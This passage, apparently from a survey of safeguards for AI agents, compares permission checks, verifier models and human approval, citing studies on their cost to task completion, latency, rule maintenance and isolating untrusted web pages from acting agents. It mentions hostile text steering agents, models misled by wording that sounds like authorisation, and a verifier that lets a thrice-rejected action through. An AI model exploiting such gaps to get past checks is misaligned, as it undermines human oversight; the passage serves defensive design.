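The most obvious drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks when the system refuses some of their actions. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. It solved 41.7% of the tasks with a shell and no review, but only 27.0% when limited to tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks off, but L3M's developers hadn't yet tuned it for performance, so permissions explain only part of the gap between the two systems.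 In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a system that narrowed authority at each handoff lowered agents' task performance by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

A refusal sets the work back more if the agent can't find an acceptable alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that term, tested two small open models on airline and retail customer service. After a blocked action, the agents completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Checking also multiplied token use by 2 to 2.8. However, after three rejected attempts in one turn, the system accepted the last one so that the conversation could continue. That rule may have caused some of the unsafe results, so the study is a poor guide to what strict enforcement would achieve.

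Fixed rules cause little delay. Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle computer. Jing's gate was fast at first, but once the log had 50,000 entries, some lookups took 676 milliseconds until Jing changed how the system searched it. Review by a model is much slower. In L3M, it added a median of 8.6 seconds and about 2.6 extra model calls to each reviewed action, with no clear effect on how many tasks the agents solved. The people in Hossain and colleagues' study took even longer, even though they were already waiting at the screen.

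Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date, and loosening a rule can block work that was previously allowed. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The system uses the first permission on its list that fits, and the permission for B comes before the one for A. A developer then widens the permission for B to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the developer never intended. The researchers built a tool to catch such problems. In a set of 51 rule changes that they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't.

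Separating roles also loses information, as happened in TeamBench when executors worked from the planner's messages. Designers sometimes restrict information deliberately. In one L3M arrangement, an agent with no permissions reads an untrusted web page and can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to the agent that acts, which limits the influence of hostile text but also excludes useful details. If the theatre used this method to check whether customers' emails asked for a refund, it would miss a customer's explanation that they had changed banks.

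### What rules can check and what needs judgement

Fixed rules work when the software has all the facts it needs and someone can state the test exactly. Many of the theatre's checks meet both conditions, but each leaves a related question open.

| A fixed rule can check | Someone still has to judge |
|---|---|
| The manager's account approved the file | Whether the manager looked at it properly |
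| The file hasn't changed since approval | Whether the approved file was right |
| Every refund matches a booking, and none appears twice | Whether customers who took seats for another night are still owed money |
| The total is under $10,000 | Whether a larger total would be reasonable |
| The executor used only the tools in the plan | Whether the plan does what the theatre asked |

Similarly, Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor can confirm that an approval exists, covers the exact request and is unused, but it relies on the reviewer having judged correctly.

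Jing argues that a rule can miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar form that a model would detect, and that a model can be misled by wording that merely sounds like authorisation. Jing suggests combining them, with fixed rules overriding the model on anything the rules can test, but didn't evaluate that combination.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) controls coding agents' access with fixed permissions and stored decisions, and a model judges any requests these don't cover. The model decides whether the access is necessary for the user's task and safe in that context. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it also reads the agent's explanation for each request.

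*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks checks by how objective they are. Tests with a definite result come first, followed by fixed rules, results from real use, a model's opinion and a person's approval. Only the first two are suitable for running unattended. Human approval ranks last because the ranking reflects how repeatable a check is, not how much the checker knows. The box-office manager might give different answers on different days, but may also be the only one who remembers promising a school a refund.

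Some judgements can become rules. The manager could decide once that customers who exchanged their tickets get no refund, and the gate could then apply this rule to every booking. But the next cancellation may bring a case the rule doesn't cover, such as a customer who exchanged two of four tickets, and someone has to notice it before the file goes to the bank.
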